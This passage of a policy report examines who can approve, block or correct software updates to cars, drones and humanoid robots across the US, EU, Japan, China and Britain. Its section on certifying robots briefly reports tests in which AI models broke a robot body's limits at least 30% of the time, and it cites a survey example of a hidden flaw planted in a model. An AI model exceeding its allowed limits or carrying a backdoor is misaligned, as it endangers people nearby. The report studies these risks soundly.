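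NHTSA also needs staff to read the reports it receives. It had roughly 800 employees at the start of 2025 and lost about a quarter of them that year. In the Autopilot letter alone, it asked Tesla for the software version, installation dates and driver suspensions for every car built with the system, along with drafts of Tesla's internal documents. With fewer staff, the agency can still send letters like that but will take longer to analyze the replies.

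Recall law also covers only safety. Suppose a manufacturer sent an update that reported owners' movements to a political campaign, or one that cut the range of every car whose owner had criticised the company. Neither would be a safety defect unless it made a crash or an injury more likely, so owners would have to rely on privacy, consumer or contract law. A command that stopped cars in moving traffic would clearly be a safety defect, but one that kept a million cars from starting in their owners' driveways probably wouldn't be.

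If a company's leaders deliberately misused the fleet to cause harm, NHTSA would also be asking that same company for the repair. The agency could seek fines and go to court, and a judge could order the company to comply, but someone with the signing keys would still have to sign the correction. If the company failed to repair a car within a reasonable time, it would owe the owner a replacement or a refund. A refund would not require a signing key, but the owner would no longer have a car, and the company would keep the same control over the rest of the fleet.

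## Where must updates be approved first?

Under American law, NHTSA cannot stop an update before it goes out. In the European Union, Japan and China, manufacturers need approval before releasing some updates, so authorities there can block a change to the driving software before it reaches any customer's car.

### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA may test the cars later. Updates work the same way, so a company that believes its new software is safe and lawful can send it out without waiting for approval.

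Most other large car markets use type approval. An authority examines a sample vehicle and its documents, then lets the manufacturer sell every car of the same design. This worked well when cars didn't change after leaving the factory. After an update, the car on the road may no longer match the one the authority examined.

Tesla's driver-assistance system shows how much the two approaches can differ. North American drivers are already getting version 15. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a European version in April, and The Next Web (2026) noted then that Tesla was already preparing something more advanced. RDW warns that the European and American versions are not comparable. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla must tell RDW about safety-critical incidents and report on the system's performance at least once a year.

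### UN Regulation No. 156

*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) sets the rules for updates in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. It covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles that accept updates, but not drones or humanoid robots. The EU began applying it to some new vehicle types in July 2022, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. Since July 2026 it has also covered new cars of older types if the manufacturer sends them updates that affect approved features.

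The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the procedures it uses to prepare, check, record and deliver updates. According to RDW's *Software updates*, the certificate follows an audit and lasts at most three years. RDW keeps checking during that time and can withdraw the certificate early. If the certificate merely expires, the manufacturer's existing vehicle approvals remain valid.

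The second element is a software identification number, or RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so the steering software under Regulation 79 would have an R79SWIN. For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps a register listing the relevant software versions and their hashes before and after every update. An inspector can use the car's diagnostic port to read the RXSWIN, or the software versions if the car doesn't store an RXSWIN.

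To decide whether an update needs approval, the manufacturer must then check whether it affects any approved system, whether it adds, changes or switches on a function that was absent or inactive when the authority approved the car, and whether the old test results still cover the car. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must seek an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it can send the update without seeking approval.

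The manufacturer applies this test itself, so it has the same incentive as an American company deciding whether an update is a repair or an improvement. Unlike the American company, it must record its reasoning for every update and whether it sought approval, and the authority can ask to see the record.

Manufacturers also have some choice of which authority to use. Germany reported a case in which one country's authority had certified the update system and another's had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. In March 2026 it proposed that one authority do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. Britain warned in a submission that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities. By May, both countries had joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a proposal on the subject.

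Cars already on the road raise another difficulty, because type approval was designed for new cars. Zastrow (2021), a Stellantis engineer, pointed out in the presentation *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* that updates to registered cars also depend on national law. Countries are still discussing how a manufacturer should extend the approval of a model it no longer makes.

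### One update, step by step

In November 2026 RDW approved changes Tesla had requested to its driver-assistance system. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reported that the software could previously exceed the speed limit by up to 50% and would now exceed it by at most 10%. Where the limit is 80 km/h, that lowers the maximum speed from 120 km/h to 88 km/h. The system will also be renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, and RDW expects the new name to appear on the car's display and in the manual.

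Under Regulation 156, Tesla first has to work out which approved features the update affects. Speed control is one of them, so Tesla needs RDW's agreement. The new name probably matters too, since it changes what the car tells the driver about the system. A fix to the music player normally wouldn't affect an approved feature, so Tesla could send it without RDW's agreement after recording why none was needed.

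RDW can then accept that the car still complies, ask for a new test report, or refuse. A lower speed cap is fairly easy to check on a road with a known limit. A retrained driving model is much harder to check, because any of its behaviour may have changed.

Once RDW agrees, Tesla changes the identification number, updates the register and releases the software. Drivers must be able to see what will change before installation starts. The car needs enough power to finish, and if the installation fails it must be able to restore the old software or enter a safe state.

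Like NHTSA, RDW holds no signing key, and Regulation 156 doesn't require cars to check for an authority's signature, so Tesla's cars would install the update even if RDW hadn't approved it. RDW can legally block the update and could withdraw Tesla's certificate or approval afterwards, but it has no technical means of stopping the installation.

This update made the cars more cautious, but until it arrived they could still exceed the speed limit by half. RDW had approved the system with that larger margin in April, so prior approval had not kept this behaviour off Dutch roads.

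### How long Tesla has waited

RDW spent more than 18 months assessing and testing Tesla's FSD Supervised, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. In November 2025, RDW expected Tesla to show in February that it met the requirements, and RDW approved the system on 10 April. Most of RDW's approvals must be far more routine, since it issues about 50,000 a year for vehicles and components.

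By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system, and RDW reported no relevant incidents. That is encouraging, but the distance is too short to show much about rare crashes. Even with no relevant incidents so far, the true rate could be as high as one per 8 million kilometres at the usual 95% confidence level. Dutch road deaths are much rarer, at roughly one per 200 million kilometres driven.

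The approval covers only the Netherlands for now, because parts of the system depart from existing European rules. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, cites a speed setting that adapts to other traffic. Member states must vote before the European Commission can authorise the system across the EU, according to The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). Any country can also accept the Dutch approval on its own.

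The EU vote on Tesla's FSD keeps being postponed. Loupia (2026), in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*, reported that the committee would discuss it for 25 minutes on 6 October and could not vote before December. On 25 November Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*, counted 12 of the 27 states in favour and reported another postponement. Tesla needs 15 states representing 65% of the EU's population, so three more small countries might not be enough. In December the Commission still wanted safety changes, according to Matta in *Tesla FSD*.

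Some governments had worried about speed, so the lower cap looks like a concession to win votes. If so, the wait for approval led to a change in a disputed behaviour policy before most of Europe had it. In the United States, Tesla's rolling-stop feature was on the road for 15 months before NHTSA got it removed.

Manufacturers can also pressure an authority while they wait for approval. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes messages obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. The bill was small compared with the sales at stake, and RDW still took more than 18 months.

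### Japan and China

Japan regulates changes to cars already in use. Since November 2020, its Road Transport Vehicle Act has required permission from the transport ministry for "specified modifications", which include sending software that could make a car breach safety standards if done incorrectly. The applicant must show that it can manage updates and cybersecurity competently, and that the modified car will comply. The duty applies to whoever provides the update, so an outside software company can need permission too. The Japanese rule avoids much of the European uncertainty about registered cars.

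China regulates vehicle updates through filing, approval and recalls. A manufacturer must file an update with the authorities before sending it, and some updates also need approval. The industry ministry and the market regulator tightened the rules in a joint notice of 25 February 2025, which the law firm CMS describes in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. In August 2025, the market regulator published draft rules that would also bar companies from sending updates without filing first, according to Ge (2025) in *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*.

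Updates related to autonomous driving need prior approval because officials want to prevent carmakers from using them to hide defects or avoid liability (Insurance Journal, 2025). Prior approval addresses the problem NHTSA had in 2021, when Tesla sent a fix for detecting emergency lights without filing a recall.

The same report covered Xiaomi's recall of 116,887 SU7 electric cars in September 2025, because their highway driver assistance could give too little warning in extreme situations. Xiaomi began sending the fix on the day of the report. Almost six months earlier, three people had died when an SU7 crashed shortly after using driver assistance. It isn't clear how much of the time in between was spent on investigating, writing the software or getting approval.

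Tesla is a clearer case of delay. In March 2025, it paused a free trial of its driver-assistance system in China while it sought approval. Matta reported in December 2026 that Musk still hoped for approval by the end of that month.

China is also writing these duties into mandatory national standards. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the rules, lists three changes that matter most for updates:

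- GB 44496-2024 requires an update management system much like the one in Regulation 156. It formally took effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment limited it to cars, buses and lorries whose makers apply for new type approvals from 1 July.
- GB 44721-2026 sets safety requirements for vehicles that can drive themselves, but only within limited operating conditions. It takes effect in July 2027.
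- A draft road traffic law would forbid unauthorised changes to automated driving functions and let authorities order a manufacturer to suspend them. Legislators published it in August 2026 and have not yet passed it.

Updates remain common despite filing requirements. ChinaEVHome's *China Sees 1,257 Vehicle OTA Feature Updates in December* (2026) reports 59 update releases by joint-venture brands in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total. Many probably changed screens and convenience features, so the figures don't show how quickly officials handle changes to driving software.

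### Britain's authorised companies

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes one company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answerable for a self-driving vehicle. This will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. The vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it before the government authorises it. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that an authorisation can carry conditions, such as motorway use in daylight only.

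The company must make sure the vehicle keeps meeting the requirements, including after updates. If it doesn't, the transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and can impose fines. A company that withholds safety information from the government may be committing a crime. The act gives a minister a power similar to California's permit power over Waymo, but it applies across Great Britain and also covers privately owned cars.

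If a company no longer exists, the act lets the transport secretary suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement. Switching off the feature in each car may be harder, because there may be nobody left to send the update.

Most of this is not yet operating. The rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, except for some provisions, including civil penalties, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology law. The government consulted on the wider scheme from December 2025 to March 2026. It had planned to have the act working in 2026 but postponed that to late 2027, according to an encyclopedia entry on the act. Ministers still have to write detailed regulations, which will determine how closely officials check individual updates.

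### New rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully self-driving cars. A manufacturer would need a safety management system and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the manufacturer would also have to test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, then monitor it after release.

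The rules come in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and they will adopt it unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where officials could write its requirements into a federal standard and still let manufacturers certify their own cars.

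Two bills in Congress would keep self-certification, and neither would require NHTSA to approve each update. The SELF DRIVE Act, as Representative Bob Latta proposed it in early 2026, would require a safety case for automated cars. It would also let each manufacturer sell as many as 90,000 cars a year that don't meet every traditional standard, up from 2,500. The bill would limit the states' power to set their own rules for automated driving, which could make it harder for California to restrict a company as it restricted Waymo, depending on how judges read the limits. The Stay in Your Lane Act, from Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal, would make manufacturers define where their systems can operate safely and prevent their use elsewhere. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

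### What a delay costs

Some simple arithmetic shows when checking first is worth the wait. Suppose that a proportion *b* of updates is harmful, that the authority catches a proportion *c* of those, and that each harmful update would otherwise cause *H* crashes before the company withdrew it. If the average update prevents *s* crashes a day once installed, a check that takes *D* days does more good than harm if

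*D* < *bcH* / *s*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in a hundred is harmful, that the authority catches half of the harmful ones, and that each harmful update would cause 50 crashes. The check then prevents an average of a quarter of a crash per update. If an ordinary update prevents one crash every hundred days, the authority can take up to 25 days to review it before the delay causes more crashes than the check prevents. If an urgent repair prevents one crash a day, the review should take no more than six hours.

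A single waiting period for every update makes little sense. But the main text of Regulation 156 contains no emergency exception, and EU law requires manufacturers to act immediately when a vehicle poses a serious risk. A manufacturer with an urgent repair to an approved feature may therefore have to act immediately and also get approval first. The authority can decide from documents without ordering new tests, and many repairs won't affect an approval. Tesla's long waits concern a new product, so they are weak evidence of how long an authority would delay a brake repair.

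Prior approval would also miss some bad updates. The Jeep update that cut power to moving cars was for communications software, so under the UN test Jeep might well have concluded that it affected no approved feature and sent it without seeking approval. If the repair had then needed approval, it could have taken longer to reach owners than the faulty update did.

Remote commands are a larger gap. Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, so an instruction for every car to stop would fall outside its approval test. An authority can therefore block a change to the cars' behaviour policy even if it has no power to block a mass shutdown.

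An emergency rule could let manufacturers restrict a function immediately and have the authority review the decision within days. Updates that add or restore functions would still need approval first. Under this rule, Waymo could have taken its cars off freeways the same afternoon, as it did. The rule would have to define "restrict" narrowly, because disabling every car in a fleet is also a restriction.

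## Who regulates robots that are not road vehicles?

Neither NHTSA's recall power nor the UN's update rules cover humanoid robots or drones. If a company sent a dangerous update to a million humanoids in homes and factories, who could order a correction would depend on the country and, in the United States, on whether the robot works in a home or a factory.

No government has yet had to deal with such an update. Drones are the closest precedent, because for more than a decade one manufacturer used software to limit where a very large fleet could fly.

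### DJI's no-fly zones

In 2013 DJI, the Chinese company that makes more drones than any other, added geofencing to its software. The drone compared its GPS position with a map and would not enter restricted zones around places such as airports and prisons. DJI (2025) describes this as a voluntary feature from a time when there were few formal drone rules. Pilots with a good reason to enter a zone could ask DJI to unlock it, and its staff answered requests around the clock.

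On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings. Pilots who accepted the update saw official maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and could dismiss an alert and keep flying. DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and parts of the EU a year earlier.

DJI chose to add no-fly zones to its drones and later chose to remove them. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) quotes an FAA spokesperson as saying that the agency "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers". The FAA does require pilots to get clearance for controlled airspace and most drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio. Because no rule required the no-fly zones, DJI didn't need permission to remove them, and the FAA would have had to write a new rule to bring them back.

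Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, gave several reasons in an interview that DroneXL (2025) summarised. About half of America's urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so a roof inspector often needed approval from the FAA and then from DJI. Rescuers lost time in the same way, although DJI had no documented case of a death caused by the delay. Welsh added that geofencing would never stop a determined wrongdoer, who could disable the GPS.

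Brendan Schulman, who used to run policy at DJI, objected that geofencing had contributed significantly to safety, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. He and Welsh could both be right. Even if criminals can get around geofencing, it may still stop careless beginners, who are probably more common.

The announcement came ten days after the Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI's drones, and some people suspected retaliation. Moore reported in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that DJI denied this. The earlier European rollout supports the company's account.

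American airports don't seem to have had a surge of drones after the zones ended. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 304 reported sightings for the last quarter of 2025, compared with 382 for the same quarter of 2019, when the zones were in force. The doubling in the headline is seasonal, since there were 617 sightings in the second quarter of 2025 and 601 in the second quarter of 2026. But these counts are weak evidence. In June 2026 airline crews reported a possible drone near Newark airport and a collision with one near New York's JFK, and investigators found no evidence of either.

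Drones were sighted over wildfires 218 times in 2025. DVIDS's *Busy airspace* (2026) attributes 184 of those sightings to two Los Angeles fires that started before DJI removed geofencing from its software. A DJI drone hit a firefighting plane there four days before the removal. Moore notes that the plane seems to have been outside the restricted airspace, so geofencing might not have prevented the collision. But ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones for the FAA, expects the removal to increase the risk of drones entering protected airspace.

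Responsibility now rests with the drone pilot. In 2025 the FAA fined several drone operators and suspended or revoked others' licences (FAA, 2026). Punishing pilots works for drones because a person usually decides where each one flies. The owner of a humanoid gives it a task and leaves most of the movements to the software, so punishing owners would do less to prevent accidents. If a humanoid maker voluntarily forbids its robots to lift a person, for example, it can replace that rule with a warning in the next update, as DJI did, unless a regulator makes the rule compulsory.

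### One faulty update, two American regulators

Suppose a company has a million humanoid robots, half in American homes and half in American factories, and an update makes them close their hands too hard.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates the home robots. *Substantial product hazards*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires a company to tell the Commission immediately if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. Most companies then agree to a voluntary recall. If the company refuses, the Commission must normally offer it a hearing before ordering it to warn owners and to repair the robots, replace them or refund the price.

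Unlike NHTSA, the Commission has been able since 2008 to choose among repair, replacement and refund itself, and the company must submit a plan for its approval. If the plan isn't working, the Commission can change it, but it must first consider whether a repair alters what the product was meant to do. For example, the quickest repair for a robot with a dangerous grip would be an update that disables its hands, which would make it safe but unable to do chores such as washing dishes.

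Hearings can be slow. The Commission brought a case against Amazon in July 2021 over hazardous goods that other companies sold through its site, and issued its final order in January 2025. While a case is pending, the Commission can ask a federal judge for an injunction, but the injunction only stops further distribution and initially lasts for up to 30 days. If a hazard is imminent, the Commission can go to court without waiting for a hearing, and the judge can order a recall, repair or refund under the *Imminent hazards* section of the U.S. Code.

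The Commission can also issue an order to a distributor or retailer, which is useful if the maker is abroad. But an importer of Chinese humanoids normally has no signing key, so it couldn't send out a software repair. It could only refund the price or collect the robots.

A consumer recall has already involved remote disablement. In 2016, Samsung and the Commission recalled about 1.9 million Galaxy Note 7 phones in the United States after some caught fire. Most owners returned their phones, and Samsung then prepared an update to stop the rest from charging. Verizon at first refused to distribute the update because customers might need their phones in an emergency. It could block the update because Samsung relied on mobile networks for delivery, but a mobile network could not block an update that a humanoid downloads over home wifi.

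The factory robots come under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates employers. OSHA has no standard specific to humanoids, so it would rely on its general machine-guarding rules and on each employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. It can fine a factory up to $16,550 for a serious violation, at 2025 rates, and require it to remove the hazard, which the factory could do by fencing off the robots or switching them off. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can ask the employer to stop work, but if the employer refuses, OSHA needs a court order to force a stop.

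OSHA generally can't order a robot's maker to correct the software unless the maker is also the employer, as Tesla would be if it uses Optimus in its own plants as planned. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority covers consumer products, so it probably wouldn't reach a robot sold only to factories.

A responsible maker would correct all one million robots at once. If it refused, the Commission could cover the robots in homes with a single case against the maker, but OSHA would have to deal with the factories one by one. At an average of 50 robots per factory, there would be 10,000 factories, and inspecting them all would take more than a quarter of the roughly 35,000 inspections that federal OSHA carried out in fiscal year 2024. OSHA also protects workers rather than visitors, so it does not cover the audiences at the shows and guided tours where many humanoids now work.

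### The Commission's year with one member

The Commission now has only three of its five members. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democrats without citing a cause. A judge reinstated them in June, and in July the Supreme Court let the president remove them again while the case continued. An appeals court ruled for the president in September 2026, and the judge closed the case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

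Douglas Dziak, one of the two remaining Republicans, resigned in August 2025. According to Mondaq, he and Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, first voted to delegate nearly all of the Commission's authority to the chairman. They did so because the law requires a quorum of three members, or two for at most six months after a vacancy. At the time of that account, no court had decided whether the delegation was lawful. A robot maker could have challenged a recall order from Feldman alone on that ground, and owners might have waited for the repair while the case was in court.

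Two new commissioners restored the CPSC's quorum on 8 September 2026 (*U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). That quorum may not last. Feldman's term ended in October, and he can stay for up to a year after that. If he leaves and nobody replaces him, the other two can act for only six months.

The Commission also has fewer people. It had about 545 employees in fiscal year 2024, and its 2026 budget request covered 459, 16% fewer. Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) reports that the 2027 request keeps the 459 posts. The administration has proposed moving the Commission's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, which would require an act of Congress.

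Former staff fear that the CPSC is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). In October the agency publicised its inspector general's finding that its leadership and management had improved. Better management would not necessarily give it enough engineers to examine a humanoid's trained model.

The dismissals also affect who ultimately decides on a recall, because a president can now remove commissioners for ordering one or for refusing to. A robot maker's risk of action by the Commission therefore depends more on its relations with the White House than it did two years ago.

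### How a radio regulator can block updates

Of American agencies, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has the most direct power to block an update to a humanoid, because robots contain radios and so need its authorisation. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it treats as a national security risk. Under rules in force since December 2025, manufacturers can't use the usual procedure for changing authorised equipment once it is on the list. This restriction would have stopped software updates even for robots that Americans already owned.

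The FCC waived the prohibition the same day for updates that reduce harm to consumers. Under FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), the waiver lasts until at least 1 January 2029 and covers security patches and updates that keep the robot working. It would cover the repair for the crushing grip, but it less clearly covers an update that teaches the robot to cook.

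Without the waiver, the CPSC could order a repair that FCC rules forbid the maker from sending. Foreign-made drones have a similar waiver. In the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026), staff promised to recommend making it permanent and extending it to similar equipment.

### Europe's four laws

In the European Union, each country's market surveillance authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous product. This power covers robots in both homes and workplaces, so the gap that the faulty grip exposes in the United States would not arise. No authority has to approve each robot update in advance, whereas RDW does approve some changes to cars. Four laws, most of them not yet fully in force, set the duties that matter most for updates.

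| Law | Main duty concerning updates | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Pay for harm from a defective update, or from a missing safety update | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Log which versions of safety software the machine has received | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Supply security updates, normally for at least five years | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
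| AI Act | Reassess high-risk AI after a substantial modification | 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Under the Machinery Regulation, a software change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. The manufacturer's planned updates are not substantial modifications, although it should have considered them in its original risk assessment. In practice, this favours the manufacturer over an independent firm that wants to install its own software on the robot.

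The regulation also limits remote commands, which few laws do. A person remotely supervising an autonomous mobile machine may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. A walking factory robot would probably count as such a machine. A home robot might fall outside the regulation, which excludes some electrical household appliances that other EU laws cover. For some machine-learning systems that perform safety functions, an outside body must assess the design before sale.

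Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must supply security updates separately from new features where feasible. An owner could then accept a patch without accepting a new behaviour policy. Manufacturers must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. A change that affects the product's security compliance or intended purpose counts as a substantial modification, and the manufacturer must assess the product again.

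The AI Act will probably matter less for humanoids than its name suggests. Eide and Holt point out that working near people does not by itself make a robot high-risk under the act. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for AI in regulated products by a year and appear to have left AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation. Where the high-risk duties apply, the people overseeing the system must be able to halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

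The Product Liability Directive deals most directly with a manufacturer's continuing control. A manufacturer could once defend itself by showing that the product had no defect when it went on sale. It now loses that defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of a safety update, that was still within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. If the robot crushed a worker's hand, the worker could therefore sue the manufacturer over an update sent years after the sale, but the factory couldn't use the directive to claim for lost production.

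Once the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, a maker will have to supply security patches for its robots throughout the support period, so it won't be able to escape this liability by giving up the ability to update them.

### China's standards for humanoids

Because Agibot and Unitree sell so many of the world's humanoids, Chinese rules could affect fleets outside China. In late 2025 the industry ministry set up a technical committee for humanoid standards. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, and Agibot's co-founder, Peng Zhihui, are among its vice-chairs.

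In February 2026 the committee published a framework that sorts standards into six groups, one of which covers safety and ethics. Committees will write most of these standards later. Such standards are usually voluntary in China unless a law makes them compulsory, and the framework gives officials no power to approve an update or stop a fleet.

Chinese officials would have to use general product law to deal with a faulty household robot. Since 2020 China's market regulator has been able to order recalls of defective consumer goods. China requires carmakers to file updates in advance but does not appear to require this of humanoid makers, so officials would probably learn of the crushing grip after customers did, as US officials would. Their one advantage over the CPSC would be that the people with the signing keys for most of these robots work in China.

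### Proposals for certifying robots

Researchers have begun to propose checks designed for robots that run on large trained models. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the security and privacy research on such robots and classifies 96 papers in four layers. From innermost to outermost, the layers are the model; the robot's sensing, planning and movement; outside services such as cloud servers and software suppliers; and regulation, accountability and harm to society.

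The survey assigns each problem to the layer where it starts, even if the harm appears elsewhere. For example, if someone plants a hidden flaw in a model and the robot later injures a person, the problem belongs to the model layer. An accident investigator could use the same method to decide whether the model's supplier, the robot's maker or a cloud company should be held responsible for a bad update. Gong and colleagues offer the method for organising research and did not test it for assigning legal responsibility.

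Eide and Holt's proposed ARC scheme is closer to a working procedure. Developers first test the robot's AI model on physical safety, then an independent body certifies the whole robot, and finally the site where the robot will work grants permission.

Only the first stage is based on published test results. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked leading models of 2025 to respect the limits of a particular robot body, and every model broke those limits at least 30% of the time. Those models are more than a year old, and the test measured models rather than complete robots. The second and third stages are untested proposals. Eide and Holt demonstrate them with invented scores for a care-home robot, and they have not fully worked out how assessors would produce real ones.

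To work with less supervision in a care home, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. That allows one intervention in the whole trial. Suppose that a robot's true rate is twice the limit, so that it needs two interventions in 400 hours on average. If they occur at random, the chance of seeing no more than one is

e^(−2) × (1 + 2) ≈ 0.41.

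A robot that is twice as bad as the limit would therefore pass about 41% of the time. A longer trial would catch more of these robots, but each robot needs its own authorisation, so even the 400-hour rule would take 400 million hours for a million robots. That is a year's work for about 200,000 full-time supervisors, if each watched one robot at a time. Regulators would have to count some of the evidence from one robot towards others of the same model, which the scheme avoids because sites differ.

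ARC is more useful after an update. If a robot starts to need too much help, its authorisation lapses and it drops to a more closely supervised level without anyone deciding. An injury that needs treatment revokes the authorisation altogether. A bad update could still hurt people in many places before the problem appeared in the records, but the robots would then lose their authorisation even if the maker denied that anything was wrong.

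Someone would still have to enforce that loss of permission on robots that accept commands from their maker. Eide and Holt leave open who should be able to issue, suspend and revoke the certificates. They suggest private bodies, industry or public-interest groups, national regulators, or some combination.

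## What can an owner refuse?

The owner is usually nearby when an update arrives, while a regulator may learn that the update is bad only after it has hurt someone. In many cars, the owner sees a prompt before new software is installed and can press "later" or ignore it. How much refusing helps depends on what the owner bought and what stops working afterward.

### Owning the machine, licensing the software

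Someone who buys a car owns the hardware and can sell or scrap it without asking the carmaker. The carmaker keeps the copyright in the software and normally gives the buyer a licence to use a copy under certain conditions. American copyright law lets the owner of a copy, but not a licensee, adapt it if that is essential to running it on a machine.

Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors, argued in a 2015 filing with the US Copyright Office that a farmer who buys a tractor receives an "implied license for the life of the vehicle to operate the vehicle". American law generally forbids breaking software locks, even on one's own machine, and Deere was opposing a request to let owners do so for repairs. Deere lost, and since 2015 an exemption, which officials reconsider every three years, has let owners of cars and tractors break the locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify them.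 A 2021 exemption for household devices covers repair but not modification, so the owner of a home humanoid probably has less freedom than the owner of a car.

Neither exemption gives the owner a signing key. If a car accepts only software signed by its maker, the owner may have the right to change its behaviour policy but no practical way to do it. Refusing an update is easier because the owner doesn't have to do anything.

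### What a refusal costs

Tesla's owner's manual tells drivers to install every update as soon as it is available. If an owner doesn't, the warranty won't cover any resulting harm, and some features may stop working. Once an update is installed, the owner can't go back to the previous version. Owners can also ask Tesla to cut the car's data connection. The car will still drive, at least at first, but they lose remote updates and the phone app, and Tesla's privacy notice warns that the car may suffer "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability".

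1X launched its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month to rent. When NEO can't manage a chore, the owner can let a 1X employee watch through its cameras and operate it remotely. 1X promised that owners would approve these sessions and could put rooms off limits. An owner who never approves a session keeps more privacy but gets only what the robot can do alone. When the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried NEO before the launch, she saw it do nothing without a human operator. A renter who objects to the software is in a weaker position than an owner and may have to send the robot back.

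Waymo does not ask its passengers to accept or decline updates. They accept terms of service for a ride in a car that the company controls. They can ask the car to pull over, or they can take another taxi next time. Pedestrians and the drivers of other cars have not agreed to any terms.

Under European consumer law, a seller of goods that contain software must supply the updates needed to keep them working as the contract promised. A buyer who ignores such an update after a clear warning can't hold the seller responsible for faults it would have prevented. If an update makes a phone app significantly worse, the user can often cancel the contract, but that right doesn't cover software built into a car or robot. The Cyber Resilience Act will require an easy way to opt out of automatic security updates for robots, but not for cars.

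### Is an unwanted update a trespass?

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, called products like these "tethered appliances" in *The Future of the Internet* (2008). The maker of a tethered appliance decides what it runs and can change it after the sale, whereas the owner of a personal computer could install anyone's program on it. Zittrain understood why people might prefer tethered appliances, since the openness of computers also exposes them to viruses. But he worried that courts and governments would use the maker's control too. In 2006, after a jury found that EchoStar's video recorders infringed TiVo's patents, a Texas judge ordered EchoStar to disable recording on most of the machines already in customers' homes. An appeals court put the order on hold. The customers, who had paid for the recorders and broken no law, were not parties to the case.

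*The Internet of Torts* (2019), by Rebecca Crootof, also a law professor, examines what owners can do about such interference. In one example, the maker of an internet-connected garage door opener cut off a customer after he left an angry review. Crootof found that contract law and tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts, together protect companies. The terms of sale disclose the company's power and limit its liability, and judges can then treat the buyer as having agreed to whatever the company does. Crootof proposes making companies liable for more of the foreseeable harm they cause. That would help an owner whose car won't start in an emergency, but it might also make a company hesitate to switch off a dangerous robot, so any new liability would need an exception for genuine safety measures.

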